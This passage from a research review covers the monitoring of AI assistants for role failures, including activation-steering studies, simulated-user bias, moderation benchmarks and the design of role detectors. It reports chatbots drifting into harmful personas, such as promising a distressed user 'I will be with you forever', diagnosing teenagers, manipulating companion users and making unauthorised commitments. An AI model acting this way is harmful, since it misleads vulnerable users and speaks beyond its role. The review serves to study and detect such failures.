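Steering confirmed that the axis affects how a model presents itself. When the researchers told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally said Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the assistant end of the axis, it said it was born in São Paulo.

#### Where models drifted

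The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to their usual position when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

In one staged conversation, a user was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. Qwen's position on the axis fell during the conversation, and it eventually promised, "I will be with you forever". The researchers replayed the same user messages while raising any activation that fell below a set minimum on the axis. This time Qwen still offered support, but it also encouraged the user to seek contact with other people.

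Much of this signal can be predicted from the text. The researchers used a small separate model to convert each user message into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning. These embeddings explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. A reading on the axis may therefore mostly reflect what the user has just asked about, which a developer could learn more easily from the log.

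#### Predicting harmful replies

To test whether position predicts harm, the researchers had a model answer an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles, then asked it a harmful one. They used ten opening questions per role and tried 440 harmful questions after each opening. The further an opening reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model gave a harmful answer next. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. Replies at the assistant end very rarely led to harmful ones, but replies far from it did not reliably lead to them. The angel and demon roles were about equally far away, and only the demon was especially likely to give harmful answers.

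The axis measures something close to capacity but would probably miss some failures of capacity. Lu and colleagues list "lawyer" among the roles near the assistant end, so a chatbot that began calling itself the tenant's solicitor might hardly move along the axis. A chatbot could also move a long way without any failure, as it would if it talked like a pirate at the user's request. The researchers did not test whether an agent's position on the axis changes when it speaks for the wrong party or exceeds a price limit.

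### The user role vector

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for a direction that separates the two sides of a chat. They took 720 real dialogues, 30 from each of 24 types of conversation, and had a model reflect on each one twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. Both reflections were about the same conversation, so subtracting the averages largely cancelled out the topic. Comparing users' messages with assistants' messages would also have captured differences in content, since users ask questions and assistants explain things.

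They tested the result mainly on Qwen 3.5 9B by asking it to write requests for 100 tasks, such as assembling flat-pack furniture. An LLM judge scored each request from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how gradually it gave information. The average score was 1.51 without steering and 3.76 with strong steering towards the user at the most responsive layer. Steering towards the assistant lowered it to 1.05. For the furniture task, the unsteered model wrote a long, orderly request, while the model steered towards the user began "Hi, I need help assembling a piece of flat-pack furniture."

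Steering was much less successful at reproducing users' behaviour than their writing style, which is what these scores measure. In one test, the model read real conversations and predicted after each turn whether the user would give up. Steering raised the share of conversations in which it predicted an early exit from 48 to 67 per cent, but the model identified the right turn only 4.4 per cent of the time, with or without steering. In simulated maths lessons, strong steering made the model express doubt in 57 per cent of its messages, compared with 34 per cent for real students.

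#### The link with realism

Jeong and colleagues also measured the signal without steering, in 3,150 simulated maths lessons that a judge had rated for how closely they resembled lessons with a real student. Stronger user-role activation correlated with greater realism (0.426). Some of this was due to length, since user-like messages tend to be short, and the correlation fell to 0.314 when the researchers controlled for length. The correlation was stronger for writing style (0.518) than for the simulated student's behaviour (0.195).

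This is the closest any of these studies came to comparing an unaltered internal signal with a judgement of the text in the same conversations. The two were moderately correlated, but the correlation may partly reflect the prompts. The researchers pooled lessons from seven kinds of prompt, and a prompt that raised both activation and realism would produce a correlation even if activation didn't predict which of two lessons from the same prompt was more realistic.

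### Why simulated users talk like assistants

Developers often test assistants on simulated users, which are usually chat models told to play a customer or a student. These simulators tend to be polite, organised and reluctant to give up. Researchers call this fault assistant bias. It resembles echoing, in which agents acting for customers began to talk like hotel staff.

Measurements of the user role vector support the explanation that a model falls back on the role it was trained for. Jeong and colleagues compared the vector with directions for 20 traits typical of assistants, and most of them, including "cooperative" and "accommodating", pointed away from it. The opposition was modest, but it suggests that a model trained to be cooperative has to work against that training to sound like a user. In 100 longer simulated conversations, user-role activation also declined over time for all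 four user descriptions the model was given, so a simulator could start out as a convincing customer and gradually go back to sounding like an assistant.

That last step still needs a direct test. The researchers found a decline in activation, but they did not show that the messages became more assistant-like at the same rate. Real users may also change how they write during a long conversation, so a developer would need to run those users' messages through the model for comparison.

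Assistant bias has practical drawbacks. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant, each with a different user simulator. They then asked 283 people to work on writing tasks with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with a chat model playing the user won 51 per cent of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. One trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58 per cent. In a separate benchmark, using a larger chat model to play the user did not significantly improve results.

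Research on role shifts has the same problem. Lu and colleagues also simulated the users in their drift experiment. People checked that the transcripts seemed natural, but real users might change the subject or leave before a model had drifted as far.

A booking agent is also difficult to assess because it is an assistant to the guest and a customer to the hotel. A reading near the assistant end wouldn't show whether the agent was serving the guest or the hotel. A developer could instead have the model reflect on the same bookings as the guest's agent and as hotel staff, then subtract the average activations for one role from those for the other. This would be an internal counterpart to comparing perplexity under a guest model and a hotel model. It would need testing on conversations where people had already marked the echoing.

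### Coding sessions with a different result

Lu and colleagues found little drift in coding conversations, but Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the text in *ContextEcho* and found a change after coding sessions. They collected 57 long sessions, copied each one at several points, and asked the model an unrelated question in each copy, such as which programming language it liked best. They compared the answers with those the same model gave after meaningless filler of the same length. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to a cautious assistant's manner. In the session they used to compare models, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 lower after coding work than after filler.

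The researchers also computed six features of each answer without a judge, including hedges such as "as an AI", phrases such as "I prefer", and length. Their main pattern broadly matched the judge's scores. The size of the change is less certain, because five judge models that scored one target model across all the sessions disagreed about whether it had drifted on average. Later tests found a large change in Claude Opus 5 (1.20 points) and almost none in GPT-6 (0.01).

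The two results are compatible. Lu and colleagues measured replies to coding requests, while Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask about preferences and experiences. Since a model's position on the axis depends heavily on the latest message, it could stay in its usual role while it fixes code and leave that role when someone asks about its tastes. Session length is a less likely explanation, because some models changed within the first few steps. The change also isn't necessarily a role failure. A model that answers "Python" when a user asks for its favourite language has become less guarded, but it is still speaking for the same party and hasn't taken a decision away from anyone.

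Ding and colleagues tried to reverse the change in Qwen 3 32B by steering it along the Assistant Axis. The model moved back towards the assistant end, but the judge's scores fell slightly (a rank correlation of −0.80 between position and score). They used only four steering strengths, and with four points a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about a third of the time. They also didn't check whether steering had made the answers less fluent. The experiment is weak evidence that the two signals move in opposite directions, but it does show that restoring the model's position doesn't necessarily restore its manner.

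### Choosing between the two signals

A developer can count words in any model's logs, including old logs and those of closed models. Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Someone could run a closed model's transcript through an open one, but the activations would show how the open model represents the text, not what happened inside the model that wrote it.

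Most of the work is in the preparation. The full Assistant Axis took 330,000 role-playing replies per model, and the judge had to label each one. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) found almost the same direction for English in Qwen3-32B with just 30 roles and 50 questions. Once a developer has the direction, calculating a position along it adds very little to the compute needed to run the model.

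A direction is specific to the model it came from, so a developer has to extract and check it again for each new model. It can also depend on the language. Yoo and colleagues extracted the axis separately in 31 languages and compared each version with the English one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Spanish scored 0.911 and Swahili 0.378, while two separate English extractions scored 0.969 against each other. In all 30 other languages, the model's average ordinary state was below the minimum position that Lu and colleagues had set for English, so a detector with that threshold would raise constant false alarms. Yoo and colleagues used machine translation that no native speaker had checked, but translation errors alone are unlikely to explain such a consistent result. Text markers also need adapting to each language, but a developer can see why they fail,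 as when a list of English pronouns is used on Italian text.

Text markers and internal signals also overlap. Yoo and colleagues used automatic descriptions of the model's internal features and found explanatory phrasing and personal pronouns at the assistant end of the axis in most languages, and poetic language at the other end. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) used probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations, and found evidence that models infer who is speaking largely from style. If so, text markers are among the cues a model uses to tell speakers apart, and an internal signal may make the same mistakes as a detector that reads the text. When an assistant writes "Yes, go ahead and send it" in the tenant's manner, both could identify the tenant as the speaker.

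Agreement between the two signals is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. None of these studies compared them on hand-coded role failures. A developer with an open-weight booking agent could do so by recording its activations during ordinary use, having coders mark the failures from the transcripts and role records, and checking whether position helps find failures that the text markers miss.

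## Testing whether role flags catch what content classifiers miss

Many developers already run a content classifier on their assistant's messages. A role detector is worth adding only if it catches failures that the classifier misses, without giving reviewers too many false alarms. No published study appears to have compared the two on AI assistants, but several have done parts of that comparison.

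### The experiment

The developer draws conversations at random from the product's logs. Two coders label each one for role failure using the role record, without knowing what either program flagged, and label harmful content separately. The developer then runs both programs on the same conversations and sorts the role failures by which program caught them. Here are invented results for 100 failures:

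| | Role detector flags | Role detector passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content classifier flags | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Content classifier passes | 74 | 16 | 90 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The most important number is 74, the count of failures that only the role detector caught. Any program that flags more conversations will catch some extra failures by luck. If the role detector flagged 575 conversations out of 10,000, flagging the same number at random would catch about 5 of the 90 failures that the content classifier missed. The content classifier would also catch more failures with a lower threshold. For a fair comparison, the developer should lower the classifier's threshold until it flags as many conversations as the two programs do together, and then count again.

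A role detector built on a large language model might also outperform a content classifier just because it uses a better model. To rule this out, the developer can give one model the same transcripts twice, once with a harm policy and once with the role record. If the model finds the failures only with the role record, the difference comes from the instructions.

Labelling may be the hardest step. In *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026), people judged whether 60 outputs helped someone manipulate another person. Their agreement was low (alpha 0.49), partly because they had to reason about intent and role. A record of the assistant's role would settle some of those questions in advance.

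Some tests already score role and content separately. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) rated 18 chatbots in conversations with teenagers about mental health. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 26.5 per cent of the ratings for acute harm and 44.3 per cent of those for medical and therapeutic boundaries. In one example, a chatbot avoided diagnosing a persistent teenager at first, but by the seventh message told them that they had depression. *Do No Harm* (2026) gives an example of what the role detector is meant to catch. A counselling assistant refused a harmful request but suggested two psychiatric diagnoses, and its reply scored 0 for harmful content and 1 for impersonation.

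### What moderation systems have missed

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 68 real conversations in which a chatbot had caused trouble for the company running it. They wrote a corrected version of each and ran both sets through moderation systems.

| System | Failures caught, out of 68 | Corrected versions wrongly flagged, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
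| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

The last three are general language models that the researchers prompted to act as moderators. The table gives counts because the researchers calculated their "false positive rates" by dividing the false alarms by the number of flags, not by the 68 corrected conversations.

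The language models did much better, but they received the whole conversation and a list of failure types that the researchers had drawn from these incidents. Perspective and OpenAI Moderation checked one message at a time against their own categories. The totals also mix different problems. Some failures involved unauthorised commitments, such as promising free products, but more than a third of the incidents involved misinformation.

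*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li et al., 2026) tested moderation models on simulated conversations with AI companions. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard had F1 scores of zero for disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity, even after the researchers adapted them to these categories. They never correctly identified these harms, though they may have flagged some cases as another kind of harm. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 48 out of 100 on the same four categories, and a model the researchers trained on such failures averaged 56. These harms concern how a companion treats its user, which overlaps only partly with whom it speaks for or what it may decide.

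The same study shows why single messages are a poor test. Failures occurred in 9.8 per cent of one-turn conversations and 28.1 per cent of seven-turn conversations. In 84 per cent of the seven-turn conversations with a failure, the companion's first reply was acceptable.

Content classifiers can work well on long conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) measured AUROC, the chance that a system scores a random risky conversation above a random safe one. Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 on conversations written by people, while Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695 on them, despite a nearly perfect score on synthetic conversations. Qwen3Guard's zeros on companion harms are therefore probably due more to what it checks for than to the length of the conversations.

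### Predicting personal attacks on Wikipedia

The closest completed comparison is a study of conversations between people. In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) tried to predict from only the first comment and first reply which initially civil discussions between Wikipedia editors would end in a personal attack.

The researchers first used Perspective, which scores text for toxicity, to find discussions that began civilly and later turned toxic. They kept an attack only if all three crowdworkers who read it agreed that it was one. They then paired each discussion with one from the same talk page that stayed civil, so that a program couldn't succeed just by learning that some topics cause more quarrels. This gave 635 pairs. For each pair, the program had to choose the discussion that would turn hostile. The researchers tested it on each page after training it only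 on other pages.

One set of features recorded politeness cues, such as thanks, hedges, direct questions and sentences that begin with "you". Another recorded the type of opening, such as an offer to coordinate work or a dispute over a fact. The researchers found these types by grouping phrases that tended to draw similar replies.

| What the program used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All the words, without their order ("bag of words") | 56.7% |
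| Type of opening | 59.2% |
| Politeness | 60.5% |
| Politeness and type of opening | 61.6% |
| Perspective's toxicity score | 60.5% |
| Toxicity score, politeness and type of opening | 64.9% |
| People's guesses, on 100 pairs | 72.0% |

In the most relevant result, accuracy rose from 60.5 to 64.9 per cent, or about 28 more correct pairs out of 635, when the researchers added markers of politeness and opening type to Perspective's toxicity score. They considered the toxicity score an unfair comparison because Perspective had been trained on Wikipedia comments and used to help select the data. But the selection also put Perspective at a disadvantage, because it removed every discussion whose opening scored 0.4 or more for toxicity and so left little variation to learn from.

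The 2018 markers lost their advantage over bag of words in *Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019), which let programs update their predictions after each comment. The paper's error rates imply that both methods were right about 60.6 per cent of the time on Wikipedia. On Reddit, bag of words was right about 60 per cent of the time and the markers about 57 per cent. A neural network beat both, with 66.5 per cent on Wikipedia and 63.4 per cent on Reddit.

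*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) later compared 13 neural models. The best reached 69.2 per cent on Wikipedia, and all 13 wrongly predicted an attack in roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the civil discussions. None received the politeness markers as a separate input, so it is unknown whether the markers would still improve the predictions.

This research shows that markers can add to a content score, but also that a better model of the text may learn much of the same information. It doesn't show how large either effect would be for role failures. It also concerns predicting a future personal attack, whereas a role failure is already in the message.

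### Ruling out easier explanations

A role detector can score well for the wrong reasons, and each of the following controls tests for one of them.

The developer swaps the speaker labels on lines that either party could have written, such as "Yes, that's fine", and runs the content classifier and the role detector again. The swap should change the role detector's score but can't change the classifier's, which depends only on the text. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) ran a similar test on assistants, giving 41 models the same cases as if from a clinician, a caregiver or a patient. The models recommended consulting a professional in 95 per cent of replies to caregivers and patients, but in 66 per cent of replies to clinicians. A detector that treated the lack of this advice as a sign that the assistant was acting as a doctor would flag replies to clinicians about seven times as often as the other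 replies, even where leaving it out was reasonable.

**The conversations in each pair should cover the same topic.** Zhang and colleagues paired conversations from the same talk page, and Le Jeune and colleagues paired each conversation with a corrected version. GPT-4o drafted those corrections before people edited them, so a detector trained on these pairs might learn to recognise GPT-4o's style. Having one model write both versions would be safer.

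The developer **masks the content words** by replacing nouns, main verbs and numbers with placeholders, so that "We look forward to having you with us" becomes "We [verb] forward to [verb] you with us". If the detector still flags the line, it is not relying only on hotel vocabulary. The detector should stop flagging some failures, because nobody can tell whether "We'll take it at [number]" exceeds a limit.

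Another test is to shuffle the messages in each conversation and see whether the role detector's accuracy falls. When Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil shuffled the comments, their network's accuracy fell from 66.5 to 65 per cent on Wikipedia and from 63.4 to 59.5 per cent on Reddit. A role detector's accuracy should fall further, because whether "yes" gives permission depends on the question before it. If its accuracy doesn't fall, the detector is probably judging each message in isolation.

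**A detector should be tested on products and models that were entirely excluded from its training data.** The companion-harm model that Liao and colleagues trained had an F1 of 77 for telling safe from unsafe replies on its own test set, but 59 on real conversations from Replika, a companion app. Models also differ in how often they give disclaimers. In *Curbside Chatbots*, 21 of the 41 models included a "not a doctor" disclaimer in fewer than 2 per cent of replies. A detector trained on models that often give disclaimers could mistake another model's normal style for a role shift.

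### When failures are rare

A detector can pass all these controls and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 conversations contain a role failure, and that the detector catches 80 per cent of the failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other conversations:

correct flags = 100 × 0.80 = 80

false alarms = 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

precision = 80 / (80 + 495) ≈ 14 per cent

Reviewing the 575 flagged conversations at five minutes each would take about 48 hours, or 36 minutes for each failure found. To raise precision, the share of flags that are right, to 50 per cent, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 to about 0.8 per cent.

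A test set with equal numbers of failures and ordinary conversations hides this problem, because the same detector would have a precision of 94 per cent on it.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) warns about this in its results. It tested detectors for signs that users rely emotionally on AI companions, using four ordinary messages for every positive one. The best detector for one sign, treating the AI as a genuine companion, had an F1 of 0.70. In the full data, this sign appeared in 457 of 12,726 user messages, or 3.6 per cent. If the detector's precision and recall were both 70 per cent in the test, its precision at that rate would be about 26 per cent. The real figure might be somewhat higher, because the researchers chose half of the ordinary test messages for being hard to classify.

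### What the false alarms look like

The role record can explain many false alarms, as in these invented examples.

| Flagged line | Why the detector flags it | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| "As your doctor, I order you to rest" | It claims a profession | The user asked for a scene in a hospital drama |
| "I accept your notice and will return the deposit" | It speaks for the landlord | The assistant is quoting the landlord's email, as the tenant asked |
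| "I have lived here for six years" | It claims a human life | The tenant asked for a draft letter in her name |

Role-play can make up a large share of companion conversations. *From Reliance to Overreliance* excluded 41 of 155 transcripts because they consisted only of role-play, and researchers had to identify them by hand. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge flagged 26.7 per cent of Replika's messages for claiming a physical body. Actions between asterisks, a common way of writing stage directions, appeared in 77 per cent of the flagged messages and 25 per cent of the others. The judge may have taken many stage directions literally, but nobody checked enough of them to be sure.

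Pasted text causes similar errors. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used word lists to look for abuse in users' messages, with a rule for long messages that might contain books, fiction or code. The rule removed 21 to 25 per cent of the flags for profanity, insults, threats and sexual content.

If the developer could use the role record to dismiss 300 of the 495 false alarms in the earlier calculation, 275 flags would remain and precision would rise from 14 to 29 per cent. But the developer can't exempt all role-play, because a chatbot playing a psychiatrist may start giving real medical advice.

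### Whether an LLM judge makes markers redundant

Unlike a list of markers, an LLM judge with the role record can compare "We'll take it at $165" with a limit of $150, or check whether the user asked for a letter. If the judge did this reliably, a developer would have little reason to use pronouns and hedges as a separate main detector.

Judges do not always follow the standard they receive. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that models can do well on conventional moderation labels but fail when a written policy sets a different standard. A judge might similarly pass a polite booking because it looks harmless, even though the record forbids it.

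Judges can also flag too much. *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o predicted hostility in 73.6 per cent of a set of conversations, although only half turned hostile. In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) tested 20 models on 2,123 Replika conversations. GPT-4o did best, with 86 per cent accuracy, but most models had trouble with manipulation and flagged harmless chats. These scores may be too high, because the annotator revised the correct answers after seeing the models' predictions. Newer models may judge better, but the developer should measure this with the actual role record.

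#### Cost

Markers could reduce the number of conversations that an LLM judge has to read. Akpinar and colleagues built a two-stage system to detect eight behaviours, including claims to have human experience, a body or emotions. A lightweight classifier screened each reply and sent only suspicious ones to an LLM judge, and the system flagged a reply only if the judge agreed. On the test set, this reduced calls to the judge by 73 per cent compared with sending it every reply. Average precision rose from 0.80 to 0.86, while the share of cases caught fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76.

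On ordinary English conversations from WildChat, the two-stage system avoided 97 per cent of the calls to the judge. According to the published results for this test, the system flagged 1.5 per cent of replies, while the judge alone flagged only 0.4 per cent. The system can flag only what its judge also flags, so the rates can't both be right unless separate runs of the judge gave very different answers.

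The lightweight first-stage classifier used embeddings of the whole reply. A list of markers would take even less compute but would probably miss more, and the judge can't flag replies that the first stage has discarded. "We'll take it at $165" contains no unusual marker, so the software should check prices and permissions directly.

#### Independence and auditing

A second check helps most when its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose a judge with the same 80 per cent catch rate and 5 per cent false alarm rate as the detector reviews the 575 flags from the earlier example. If its errors are unrelated to the detector's, it will keep 64 of the 80 real failures and about 25 of the 495 false alarms, raising precision from 14 to 72 per cent. However, the two stages together will miss 36 of the original 100 failures. If the same role-play triggers false alarms in both, far more of the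 false alarms will remain.

Markers are also easier to audit. A reviewer can see which phrase caused a flag, and the same rule will give the same result next year. Someone still has to interpret the phrase, since an assistant can apologise without changing its answer.

### Other languages and new models

Much of this evidence comes from English. Zhang and colleagues studied English Wikipedia, and Akpinar and colleagues sampled only English conversations from WildChat. A direct question may predict hostility among Wikipedia editors but be ordinary in another language or community. Ideas about permission can differ too, so coders might disagree about whether an adult daughter can let an assistant book a medical appointment for her father. A developer needs local coders to help write the role record and label a test set for each language, and should report each language's results separately.

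Updates can make a detector worse without anyone noticing. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that a classifier's accuracy can fall from 95 to 80 per cent with no error signal until someone supplies correct labels. It proposes monitoring the classifier's scores for changes, for example by comparing them with a second classifier's scores. Markers could provide that comparison. If the markers and the judge suddenly disagree much more often, the developer should read some of the conversations where they disagree.

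Precision can also fall because the assistant has improved. In *SAFE-Teen*, adding a teen-aware prompt reduced Claude Opus 5.5's failures on medical and therapeutic boundaries from 44.3 to 27.7 per cent. If a similar change cut the role failures in the earlier example from 100 to 60, the same detector would make 48 correct flags and 497 false ones, and its precision would fall from 14 to 9 per cent.

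The developer can distinguish these explanations by rerunning a fixed set of tests after every update. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) built such a set from judicial opinions and used it to detect changes in how chatbots handle legal tasks. The developer could run the detector on the same coded conversations to see whether it has changed, and give the assistant the same prompts to see whether its responses have. The developer also needs to code some new conversations each time, because a new model may fail in ways the old set doesn't contain.
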